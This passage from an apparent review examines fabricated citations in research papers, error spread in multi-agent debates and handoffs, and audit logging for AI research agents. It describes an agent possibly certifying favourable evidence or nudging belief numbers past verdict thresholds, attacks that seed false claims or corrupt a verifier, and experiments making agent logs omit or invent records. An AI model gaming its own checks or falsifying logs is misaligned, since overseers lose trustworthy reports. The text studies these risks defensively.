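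Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative for several reasons. The matching rules allow for spelling errors, and a real title with the wrong authors or year usually counts as a match. The four collections hold only a fraction of the scientific literature. The audit also leaves out references without an explicit title, which were 18.2% of the data according to the supplement. In a manual check, also described there, students searched for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share that didn't exist agreed with the statistical estimate within the margin of error.

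The annual total is less certain than the monthly rates. The data end in August 2025, and the team projected the remaining months by fitting an exponential curve. Most of the total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample and appear to have scaled up the result. Their method of counting references can fairly be called "conservative", but the total would be too high if growth slowed that autumn.

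Invented references are spread thinly across papers. Papers with at least half their references unmatched have become only slightly more common, while papers with a small proportion unmatched have increased much faster. A paper with one invented reference among forty is hard to screen out because it may otherwise be sound. A familiar author's name is also little assurance that a reference is real. When the team could match the supposed author of an invented paper to a real person, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references.

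Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second audit, limited to biomedicine, as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The software compared each reference with the database record for its PubMed identifier, a number that points to one article. The team classed a reference as fabricated if it did not match that record and the cited title appeared in none of four databases.

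They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The system's precision, the share of flagged references that were really fabricated, was 91%, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system finds.

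The Lancet audit probably has low recall. In late 2025 it found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of the references it checked, while Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about twenty times higher. A likely reason is that the Lancet audit checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, out of 125.6 million. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit included an invented reference only if a person or software had attached another article's identifier to it. The steep rise in fabricated references is therefore better evidence than the absolute rate, and both audits found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024.

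Reports from computer science show a similar rise. Zhao and colleagues cite two by GPTZero on leading machine-learning conferences. GPTZero found 100 hallucinated citations in accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 and, in a separate report, more than 50 at ICLR 2026. The company sells a citation-checking tool, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, and its counts don't give a rate. Nature (2026) describes a broader analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, which found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in 2.6% of the 2025 papers, up from about 0.3% in 2024.

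All these studies concern papers that people submitted under their own names, often with help from AI, so they don't show how often an agent system cites an invented paper to support a hypothesis. They also can't fully establish what causes invented references. Zhao and colleagues find more of them in arXiv fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (r = 0.441), which makes language models a plausible main cause. But Topaz and colleagues also point to deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts.

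### How an invented reference could enter an evidence graph

Suppose a published review article cites an invented trial as evidence that compound X slows disease Y. A scaffold that follows citations could look up the trial, find a database entry and add a source node to the agent's evidence graph. Google Scholar already contains such entries because it lists works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of these entries with no real publication behind them has risen steeply since 2024. XCIENTIST requires a baseline or dataset to have a Semantic Scholar ID before its nodes can merge. This rule would offer some protection, but only while Semantic Scholar had no entry for the invented work.

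The other route is harder to detect. The agent retrieves the real review article and quotes its sentence about the trial exactly. The graph contains a genuine source, an accurate quote and a "supports" link with a high entailment score, but it has no node for the invented trial that the review cites. Review articles are a particular concern because the Lancet audit found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, as CIDRAP reports.

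Topaz described a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), he adds that other papers already cite some of the fake references and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Rasheed and colleagues argue that research tools will take in non-existent results, summarise them and eventually cite them as established findings. This prediction is reasonable, but none of these audits traced an invented reference into an agent's evidence graph.

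Repetition also makes an invented reference harder to catch. In their audit, Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if it appears in at least three Google Scholar records. This rule avoids flagging genuine works that are obscure, but it would also accept an invented title that three authors had copied from one another.

### What preprint servers, journals and conferences do

arXiv has the clearest penalty. It threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked language-model output, including hallucinated sources, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The threat works only if someone notices the reference. arXiv's moderators do not routinely audit reference lists, though automated tools can flag an unusual bibliography for them to inspect. Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had a much higher rate of invented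 references than those it accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted between 2022 and August 2025 still got through.

Journals do not reliably remove hallucinated references either. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of these references survived editing and peer review. Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit. Publishers had hardly had time to investigate papers from early 2026, so inaction on those is less damning than inaction on papers from 2023 or 2024.

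Outsiders did much of the checking at the conferences. GPTZero's NeurIPS count covered papers that had already passed review. *GhostCite* applied its own software to 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million citations, or about one in 870, as potentially problematic. These citations are candidates for checking rather than confirmed inventions.

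Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automatic reference checks before peer review, screen papers they have already published, and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on fabricated references. They also want indexing services to show readers whether a paper's references have passed a check. Publishers would still need people to review the results. At 91% precision, about one in eleven references flagged by the Lancet system would be a false alarm, so automatic penalties would punish authors whose sources were real.

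## What debate and handoffs between agents do to a false claim

Suppose the agent that searches for evidence on compound X retrieves the review article with the invented trial, and tells the other agents that X slowed disease Y in patients. One of them may look for the trial and find that it doesn't exist. Or they may repeat the claim until the final report says that every agent agreed on it. The outcome depends partly on how the agents exchange messages. In a debate, they answer and criticise one another over several rounds. In a sequential handoff, each agent receives the earlier agents' work and writes its own version.

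### Four debate protocols and what they discard

The simplest debate protocol comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023). Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and revises its own for a set number of rounds. If the scaffold saves every round, a reader can see which agent changed its answer and what it had just read. The reader can't tell from the last round alone whether the agents agreed from the start or one of them gave up a correct answer.

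Co-Scientist's tournament relies on Elo ratings. If two hypotheses have ratings R₁ and R₂ before a match, the standard chess formula gives the first an expected score of

E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

This is 0.5 when the ratings are equal. After the match, the first hypothesis has a new rating of

R₁ + K × (S₁ − E₁),

where S₁ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose, for illustration, that K is 32 and that the hypothesis about compound X, rated 1200, meets a rival rated 1300. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36. A win earns it 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the rival loses the same number. A defeat would cost it only about 12 points, because the ratings already favoured the rival.

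The rating summarises how often a model preferred a hypothesis to its rivals, but not why. During the match, an agent might object that the evidence for X comes only from cultured cells, and the judge might still prefer X because it is more novel. X then gains its 20 points, and the correct objection is recorded only in the transcript, which may not be kept. The tournament also can't expose an error that all the hypotheses share. If every candidate assumes that high Z speeds up Y, the assumption gives none of them an advantage, so the whole ranking can rest on a false premise.

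Other systems assign each agent a point of view. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a research system with two panels of three agents. Before the experiments, an innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a pragmatist considers whether the available hardware and time allow a test, and a contrarian looks for weaknesses. Afterwards, an optimist, a sceptic and a methodologist examine the results. A synthesizer merges each panel's views into one structured document. The first panel's document contains two to four hypotheses, each with a measurable prediction, a condition that would count as failure and a list of baselines. These details make the hypotheses easier to check later. But the contents listed in the paper don't include objections that the synthesizer left out.

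*TianJi An autonomous AI meteorologist for discovering physical mechanisms in atmospheric science* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a seminar among researcher agents with different specialities, such as thermodynamics. The agents first read the titles and abstracts of relevant papers and propose hypotheses without criticism. In later rounds they point out flaws in one another's proposals. An agent whose hypothesis has drawn criticism speaks first and chooses which objections to accept. After each round, a host agent scores the hypotheses on four qualities, including novelty and rationality. At the end, a chief scientist agent selects one.

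All of TianJi's agents can see the full history during the run, so minority objections are recorded somewhere, but TianJi can make its final choice without answering them. In a test about sudden turns in typhoon tracks, three researcher agents debated for six rounds and their scores rose, in one case from 33 to 38. The agents had revised their hypotheses in response to the host's scores, so the rise shows mainly that the revisions satisfied the host, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as strong proof of a high-quality scientific consensus. Ratings from meteorologists who had not taken part would be better evidence.

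### Whether debate removes hallucinations

Liu and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw on ten machine-learning topics, switching off one part at a time, including debate. They ran each version three times per topic and kept the best paper. Without debate, average quality fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10, and the number of acceptable papers fell from three to one. A manual audit found no fabricated results with or without debate.

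Debate improved the papers in this test, but an ordinary program kept invented numbers out of them. The program checks the numbers in a paper against a registry of values from completed experiments. When Liu and colleagues removed this component, the number of acceptable papers rose to five, but three of them contained values that no experiment had produced.

An agent's objection also has to change what the system does next. On one topic, a comparison of cross-validation methods, the fully automatic system completed a manuscript in which all eight methods had identical results. Liu and colleagues say the contrarian's concern about indistinguishable conditions helped flag the faulty design. Yet the automatic run ended with an uninformative comparison. Only the run with human guidance produced results that differed between methods.

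Debate looks more effective when the agents can bring in new evidence. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called PROClaim on claims about COVID-19. One agent argues for the claim, another argues against it, and three judges that run on different models vote on the verdict. In each round, both sides identify gaps in the evidence and search a collection of PubMed abstracts again. PROClaim classified 81.7% of the claims correctly, 10 percentage points more than a standard debate. Without the repeated searches, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from reading more papers, although the arguments helped determine what the agents searched for.

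Part of PROClaim's accuracy may come from how it was scored. Chowdhury and colleagues counted a claim as supported when the judges reached no conclusion. The test set contained only claims with a definite answer, so this rule turned some undecided verdicts on true claims into correct ones. An evidence trail should instead record a claim about compound X as unverifiable if the debate ends without a conclusion.

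The computation used for debate could instead let a single model answer the question many times and take the most common answer. Chowdhury and colleagues cite recent work which found that copies of one model can't reliably beat this kind of majority vote by debating. Removing the panels from AutoResearchClaw also removed the computation they used, so the fall in quality doesn't show that debate was the best use of that computation.

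*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports that six agents that exchanged answers used 3,072 tokens (word fragments) per question and reached 81.2% accuracy, while a single agent used 512 tokens and reached 80.0%. Taking a vote among six independent answers might have closed that gap with about the same number of tokens. The comparison is uncertain because the group's accuracy figure matches results from tests in which an attacker supplied false claims, and the group might have done better without an attacker.

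### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Voting works because independent voters rarely make the same mistake. Suppose three reviewing agents each approve 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and half the claims they see are true. One approval raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 80%. If the agents err independently, three approvals raise it to about 98%. But if they share a model, a prompt and retrieved papers, the second and third approvals may only repeat the first. If the agents' verdicts always match, the probability stays at 80%.

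All three reviewers of the claim that X lowers Z might read the study in cultured cells but not the paper that found no effect, because the search missed it. They would probably agree, and a fourth reviewer given the same papers would add little. Debate can make reviewers even less independent, because after the first round each agent has read the others' answers. Shahhosseini and colleagues note that better retrieval often makes a model's outputs less diverse, because the model relies too heavily on the passages it receives.

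PROClaim provides a direct example. Chowdhury and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When the agents could use only the papers from the initial search, kappa rose from 0.468 to 0.599, even though accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The judges presumably agreed more because they had seen a narrower set of evidence.

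Agreement among judges is still some evidence that a verdict is correct. Within the full PROClaim system, it was the best predictor of correctness, and Chowdhury and colleagues gave it the most weight in their confidence score. When the judges are the same and the evidence is comparable, a unanimous panel is more likely to be right than a divided one. But a unanimous panel in one system isn't necessarily more reliable than a divided panel in another, because the divided panel may have read more widely.

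Mixing different models can help. PROClaim's mixed panel was 3.3 points more accurate than panels that relied on a single judge model. In Jamshidi's results, however, a group with two agents on each of three models had a hallucination rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than the average of 11.3% for three groups that each used one model. This may be because PROClaim's judges evaluate the case separately, while Jamshidi's agents read one another's answers for five rounds. A mix of models may offer little protection once every agent has read the same confidently stated mistake.

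### Three agents in a row

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied sequential handoffs in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt, and each later agent received the prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B.

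Software split each answer into claims and calculated a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The amplification factor is the last score divided by the first:

A = H₃ / H₁ = 0.272 / 0.422 ≈ 0.645.

A factor below 1 means hallucination decreased along the chain. The two-agent chains had a factor of 0.837, so the third agent reduced hallucination further.

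However, a second measure, factual accuracy, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same three agents. It compares the claims with a set of reference facts. Both measures can fall together because an agent can avoid an error by deleting a claim or making it vaguer. "X lowered Z by 40% in liver cells" might become "X may affect Z", which is harder to fault but no longer reports the finding.

The team also matched individual claims from one agent's answer to the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of them and weakened the error in another 19.4%. The error remained in 21.3% and became worse in 7.3%. Another 11.4% of the claims disappeared. The team classed 3.8% as overcorrected, meaning that the later agent distorted a factual claim, removed it needlessly or left it without support. The rest changed meaning in other ways. Someone who has only the final answer can't tell whether a missing claim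 was false or whether an agent deleted a true one.

The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 probably has two causes. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 appears to have always gone first, DeepSeek second and Llama third. Llama's average score across the study exactly matches the third agent's, and GPT-5.3's exactly matches the first agent's. The last answers may therefore have scored better partly because Llama tends to do well on this measure, whatever it has read.

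A separate test of all six possible agent orders helps distinguish the causes. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.418 when it came first in the main runs. Its accuracy was almost the same in both positions. Reading the other agents' drafts therefore probably reduced hallucination, but by less than the main result suggests.

The chain was also less accurate than a simpler method, in which an agent received retrieved documents. That agent had an accuracy of 0.815, though its hallucination score of 0.352 was worse than the chain's. In this comparison, retrieval was the better choice for a scientist who wants as many correct findings as possible.

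### What the hallucination score can miss

The score itself has a weakness that embeddings also cause in retrieval. Jamshidi and colleagues combine two estimates:

H = w × R + (1 − w) × J.

R depends mainly on the cosine similarity between each claim and its closest reference fact, and J comes from a language model that judges the claims. The weight w increases with similarity because the designers treat a close match as reliable grounding.

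Suppose the reference fact is that X lowers Z, and an agent claims that X raises Z. The two sentences might have a similarity of 0.9, which would make R about 0.1 if the claim triggers no extra penalty for a known pattern of error. The language model detects the contradiction and sets J to 1. If w is 0.94, the final score is 0.94 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 1, or about 0.15, so the false claim is scored as nearly sound. The language model has the least influence when a claim closely resembles the fact it contradicts.

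Conversely, a correct new claim will tend to get a high hallucination score if it resembles none of the reference facts. This may matter little for questions about photosynthesis, where a good set of reference facts can cover most of the answer. But a useful hypothesis goes beyond established facts, so a chain of agents that tried to lower this score could remove the claims a scientist wanted.

A planted error would be a better test, because researchers would know in advance which claim was false and could follow it from agent to agent. *Hallucination Cascade* includes planted errors and chains of five and seven agents in its design, but reports no separate results for them. The evidence on planted errors comes from *Collective Hallucination*.

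### How a false consensus grows

In Jamshidi's *Collective Hallucination*, six agents answer 1,317 general-knowledge questions, many of which target common misconceptions. Over five rounds, each agent reads its neighbours' latest answers and answers again. Jamshidi compares ordinary runs with runs under three kinds of attack. In a seeded attack, one compromised agent inserts false claims in the first round. In a coordinated attack, two compromised agents make matching false claims. The third attack corrupts the verifier, the component that checks claims, so it tends to accept unsupported ones.

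Jamshidi models the spread of a false claim much like an infection. The probability that one agent adopts another's claim is

P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S),

where c is the confidence attached to the claim, D is the disagreement between the two agents, S reflects their position in the network, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Confidence therefore helps a claim to spread, and disagreement slows it down. The reproduction number is the average number of further false claims that one false claim produces. Above 1, errors can sustain themselves. In the defended version of the system, the software uses P to decide which answers an agent receives, so the link between confidence and spread is partly an assumption.

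The next table compares hallucination rates in the first and last rounds when no defence is used. The ratio is calculated from these two rates, and the last column gives the amplification factor Jamshidi reports.

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 5 | Ratio | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.00 | 0.94 or 1.00 |
| Coordinated attack | 7.1% | 11.2% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Seeded attack | 8.2% | 14.6% | 1.78 | 1.28 |
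| Corrupted verifier | 8.9% | 16.4% | 1.84 | 1.45 |

The last two columns should match by the paper's definition. In both, errors grew under every attack and did not grow without one, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

An agent conforms when it adopts a claim because other agents hold it. After a seeded attack, the rate at which agents adopted false claims fell from 18.3% in the first round to 15.0% in the second. With a corrupted verifier, it rose from 16.7% to 18.1%. Agents may be able to resist some false claims from other agents, but this is harder when the verifier that should catch the error approves it. These figures don't isolate conformity, because an agent might also adopt a claim it would have found plausible on its own.

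Under attack, the hallucination rate rose with group size, from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve. The amplification factor was 1.18 when agents formed a ring and read only nearby agents, 1.37 when every agent read all the others, and 1.45 in networks with a few highly connected agents. A synthesizer or supervisor in a research system can occupy a similar central position, because it receives many agents' messages and many agents act on what it writes. The hallucination rate also rose with more rounds of discussion, from 8.2% with one round to 11.8% with five and 16.1% with ten.

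External verification alone reduced the rate from 11.8% to 8.9%. When Jamshidi also reduced the influence of unreliable agents and temporarily excluded the worst ones, the rate fell to 7.2%. But these defences depend on the verifier being accurate. When 30% of its decisions were randomly changed, the rate rose to 11.9%, about the same as with no defence.

*Hallucination Cascade* and *Collective Hallucination* conflict less than they first appear to, because their experiments used different conditions. Errors decreased in short chains with no attacker, where each agent wrote once and a model with a low hallucination score usually wrote last. Errors grew when someone supplied false claims, agents reread one another's output for many rounds, and a few agents or a faulty checker had a lot of influence. The two papers share a first author and both use general-knowledge subjects, so other teams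 still need to test these patterns in systems that propose hypotheses.

A confident false claim can enter the system behind compound X without an attack. The invented trial in the review article could play the same role as a planted claim. The amplification factor was only 1.03 when an attacker supplied 5% of all claims, and 1.24 at 10%. One invented trial would usually be well below 5% of the claims in a run, so these results suggest it is more likely to persist than to multiply. But if the hypothesis depends on that trial, the false claim can cause a serious error just by persisting.

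### Finding where an error entered

To find the source of an error, a reader needs the messages as well as the final report. A simplified record for compound X might contain these four:

| Message | Author | Inputs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search agent | Source 1 | X lowered Z in cultured liver cells. |
| 2 | Generation agent | Message 1 | X lowers Z. |
| 3 | Reviewing agent | Messages 1 and 2 | Objection: the only evidence comes from cultured cells. |
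| 4 | Synthesizer | Messages 2 and 3 | X lowers Z and should slow disease Y. |

The reader works backwards from the claim in message 4 until the wording changes. Message 2 contains the broad claim, but its only input, message 1, contains the narrower one, so the generation agent introduced the error. The table also shows that the synthesizer received a correct objection and ignored it. If the scaffold had discarded message 3, the reader could still have found the error, but would have concluded that no agent had objected to it.

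Each message needs an identifier, the agent and model version that wrote it, and the exact messages and passages that the model received. This list of inputs may not narrow the search for a claim's source much, because every agent in TianJi's seminar can see the whole history, and each agent in *Hallucination Cascade* receives all earlier answers. The list then has the same problem as a PROV link to a folder of forty papers. Each claim in a message therefore needs its own source, which may be a passage, a result or an earlier message.

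Recording the sources for each claim also keeps readers from counting repetition as support. Suppose five agents state that X lowers Z. If all five relied on the same study, the claim has only one study behind it. Two statements based on separate experiments would be stronger evidence, even if the other three agents disagreed.

An objection needs its own record, linked to the claim it challenges and marked as accepted, answered or unresolved. If an agent marks it as answered, the record should identify the answer and its evidence. A deleted claim also needs a record that names the agent that deleted it and gives the reason. Otherwise, an agent can remove a true but inconvenient limitation as if it were an error.

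A debate can end before the agents have resolved their objections. In PROClaim, 179 of 360 debates stopped because the agents' scores for their own performance had stopped changing much, and another 147 because the agent acting as the court was ready to decide. Only 23 stopped because a separate critic found that the debate had addressed all the key premises. The record should therefore give the reason for stopping and list any premises left unaddressed.

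A handoff should also pass on the result behind a verdict. In one test, TianJi examined the hypothesis that dry soil strengthens the pool of cold air beneath a squall line, a long band of thunderstorms. In the simulation with dry soil, the cold pool was weaker, and its temperature deficit was 20.4% smaller. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as strong validation of the hypothesis. An agent that received only the word "validated", without the prediction and the measurement, could not notice the contradiction.

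## How hypotheses and changes of belief are recorded

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), which appeared in July 2026, is a scaffold designed to link a verdict such as TianJi's to the prediction and results behind it. It works with a single agent. For each hypothesis, it keeps a permanent record of what the agent predicted, how probable the agent rated the hypothesis, and which evidence changed that rating.

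### What each record contains

The agent registers a hypothesis by calling a tool. It must state a result that could be observed in a test, a prior (the probability it gives the hypothesis before testing) and its reason for the prior. For example, the agent might predict that mice with disease Y decline more slowly when given compound X, and assign a prior of 0.35.

A hypothesis starts as "proposed" and moves to "under test". It can then close as "supported", "refuted" or, if the agent sets it aside without a verdict, "dormant". When a test produces a result, the agent attaches it to the hypothesis and labels its kind (such as simulation or literature) and its direction (supports, refutes or inconclusive). The agent then states a new probability and a reason, and the software stores both with the identifier of the evidence. A reader can therefore trace any change in belief to the result that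 caused it. However, because the evidence is attached to the hypothesis as a whole, the record doesn't show which of the three claims about X it bears on, as an evidence graph could.

The software enforces two rules. First, a computational or analytical result can change the belief in a hypothesis only if the agent certifies the result as trustworthy, with a diagnostic that covers both the set-up and the result. Otherwise the result stays in the record, marked insufficient, and the belief does not change. Second, the agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the belief in it is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if the belief is at most 0.2.

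An agent can also derive new hypotheses from existing ones. If X turns out to help mice only at high doses, the agent can refine the original hypothesis into a child that specifies high doses, while the parent keeps its own state. It can also merge hypotheses on the same question, and any parents without a verdict become dormant. The software blocks both operations unless the parents have a verdict or at least one piece of evidence, so an agent can't keep deriving hypotheses from untested ones. The record of these changes is useful to a sceptic because a supported hypothesis looks weaker if it is the fourth narrowing of an idea that kept failing.

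### From 0.35 to 0.16

In one run, the agent gave a hypothesis a prior of 0.35 and later marked it refuted, after its belief had fallen to 0.16. The software allowed the verdict because the belief was below 0.2. The log records the proposal and its prior, the evidence, the lower belief and the refutation, in that order.

Although the agent simply stated both numbers, a reader can work out how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the change. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

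odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

Lowering the belief from 0.35 to 0.16 lowers the odds from about 0.54 to about 0.19, a factor of about 2.8. The evidence as a whole should therefore have been about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. That is fairly modest evidence, and a materials scientist could open the results and judge whether they were at least that strong. But the scientist couldn't tell whether the agent had made any such estimate, because the protocol doesn't include one.

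### Three questions about materials

HEP's developers tested it on three materials-science questions, with three runs per condition. The agent could query databases, write code and run simulations that used a machine-learned approximation of the forces between atoms. Each run with HEP produced a supported rule about which structures certain compounds tend to form. The agent checked the rule by predicting the structures of compositions it hadn't examined. All the simulations relied on the same approximation, so a rule could fit them and still be wrong about real materials. The developers suggest adding more accurate quantum-mechanical calculations.

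An agent on the same model, with ordinary planning tools instead of HEP, spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit updates of belief. However, the analysis counted the two agents' updates differently. It counted one automatically whenever the HEP agent attached evidence that moved its belief. The planning agent had no such tool, so its updates counted only if it wrote them in free text and a language model classified them as updates. The HEP agent's prompt also told it to work through hypotheses in a disciplined way. The result shows that the protocol and its prompt make an agent record its changes of belief, which is what an auditor needs. The 83% figure doesn't show whether they also improve the agent's conclusions.

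The developers then repeated one of the tasks with weaker models, again with three runs each.

| Model | Hypotheses per run | Deepest generation reached | Share proposed from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 62% |

The first two columns of numbers are averages. GPT-5.5 closed every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of them open. GPT-4.1 closed all its hypotheses in two runs. In the third run, it proposed three hypotheses and abandoned them all. It had run computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. The developers conclude that a scaffold can't substitute for a capable model, which agrees with Ríos-García and colleagues' study of about 25,000 agent runs.

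Someone who looked up the three hypotheses from that failed GPT-4.1 run would find no evidence for or against them and might wrongly assume that the agent had done no tests.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

HEP's log is append-only, so the software adds events but never overwrites or deletes them. To find the current belief in a hypothesis, it replays the events in order. Yin and colleagues recommend the same design for scientific claims, so that a claim stays visible after new evidence has contradicted it. Rejected candidates and failed replications stay visible too, since a reader might otherwise see one success without learning that nine other attempts failed.

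A rule against overwriting constrains only the software that follows it. Someone with access to the file could still edit it, and HEP therefore links its events in a hash chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. For each entry, a program feeds the content and the previous entry's hash into SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. Here is a simplified chain for the hypothesis above, with invented hashes cut to three characters:

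| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposed, belief 0.35 | START | 7c1 |
| 2 | Evidence refutes, belief 0.16 | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | Verdict: refuted | e40 | 92b |

Suppose someone later changes the prior to 0.55 to make the refutation look more surprising. When a checking program recalculates the first hash, it gets, say, 3fd instead of 7c1 and reports a mismatch at entry 1. The forger can replace 7c1 with 3fd, but entry 2's hash was calculated from 7c1, so the program then reports a mismatch at entry 2. If the forger recalculates every hash to the end, the chain is consistent again, but its last hash is no longer 92b. Only someone who kept a copy of 92b outside the forger's control can detect the change.

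Cutting off the end of a log is even easier than rewriting it. If the forger deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, and the hypothesis appears to have no verdict. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for biological designs that guards against this by giving the checker a separately held copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. HEP stores its log in the run's own directory, so a laboratory that wanted this protection would have to send the latest hash to another party at regular intervals. Public logs already do something similar. Certificate Transparency, for example, records billions of the certificates that identify websites, according to *Right to History* (2026).

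### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain can protect a false entry as well as a true one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then making the software write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

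Omissions also happen without any intervention. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, the software rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had rejected and omitted replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs on GPT-5.5. The saved records looked complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for hash-chained agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach the recorder.

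Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that to find a missing event, an auditor needs a second record that the agent's own software doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept such a record by logging, from outside the software, what passed between it and the model. They checked this record and the agent's own against each other, which exposed additions as well as omissions. On the GPT-5.5 runs, this method detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

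For the GPT-4.1 run with the abandoned hypotheses, the second record could be a list of jobs from the simulation server. The list would show that the agent had run computations missing from its hypothesis records, but not whether those computations were any good.

### The agent as judge of its own evidence

In HEP, the agent that proposes a hypothesis also certifies the evidence. The required diagnostic is still useful because a reader can inspect it and object, for example, that the simulation hadn't settled before the agent took its measurement. But an agent that misunderstands a method may write a confident diagnostic based on the same misunderstanding. An agent could also certify favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. The log keeps both certified results and those marked insufficient, so a reader could compare them to look for this bias.

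Software can make some of these decisions without consulting the agent. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a system that excludes outcomes caused by the scaffold, such as interface errors and failed connections, before they can count as evidence about the world. HEP's developers propose automatic checks where a test permits them, or a separate auditing agent. An auditor running on the same model might repeat the first agent's mistakes, just as the reviewing agents in a debate might.

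The verdict thresholds are also weaker than they look, because the agent chooses the number that has to cross them. An agent ready to close a hypothesis can state a belief of 0.19 instead of 0.22, and the software will accept the refutation. Unlike a statistical test with a fixed error rate, the threshold does not limit how often the agent refutes true hypotheses.

In the experiment, the agent never overturned a hypothesis that had started with a prior above 0.7. Its priors may have been good, with high values given only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may have tended to confirm what it already believed, perhaps by choosing easy tests or explaining away bad results. The thresholds for support (0.8) and refutation (0.2) make the second explanation harder to dismiss. A hypothesis that starts at 0.7 reaches 0.8 with evidence only 1.7 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if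 it is false, but falls to 0.2 only with evidence 9.3 times as probable if it is false as if it is true. Even an agent that updated perfectly would therefore need much weaker evidence to support such a hypothesis than to refute it.

The experiment can't separate these interpretations. A better test would give agents some false hypotheses with an assigned prior of 0.8 and measure how often they refuted them. Checking what an agent had already seen when it stated each prior would also help. If it had run a simulation before registering the hypothesis, a high "prior" might already reflect the result.

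### A belief that a reader can recalculate

Instead of stating the new belief directly, the agent could state how probable the evidence would be in each case and let a program calculate the rest. Suppose the hypothesis that X slows Y has a prior of 0.35, and a small trial in mice finds no benefit. The agent estimates that such a trial would find no benefit with probability 0.3 if X works, because it could miss a real effect, and 0.9 if X doesn't work. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

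(0.35 × 0.3) / (0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.9) = 0.105 / 0.69 ≈ 0.15.

This is close to the 0.16 in the HEP run and would also permit a refutation, but a reader can now dispute a specific assumption. A scientist who knows how few mice were in the trial might say that it would miss a real effect half the time. Replacing 0.3 with 0.5 raises the belief to 0.175 / 0.76, or about 0.23, and the hypothesis stays open. The verdict depends on the trial's sensitivity, which the scientist can check from the number of animals and the expected size of the effect. Given only a belief of 0.16, the scientist could say only that it seemed too low.

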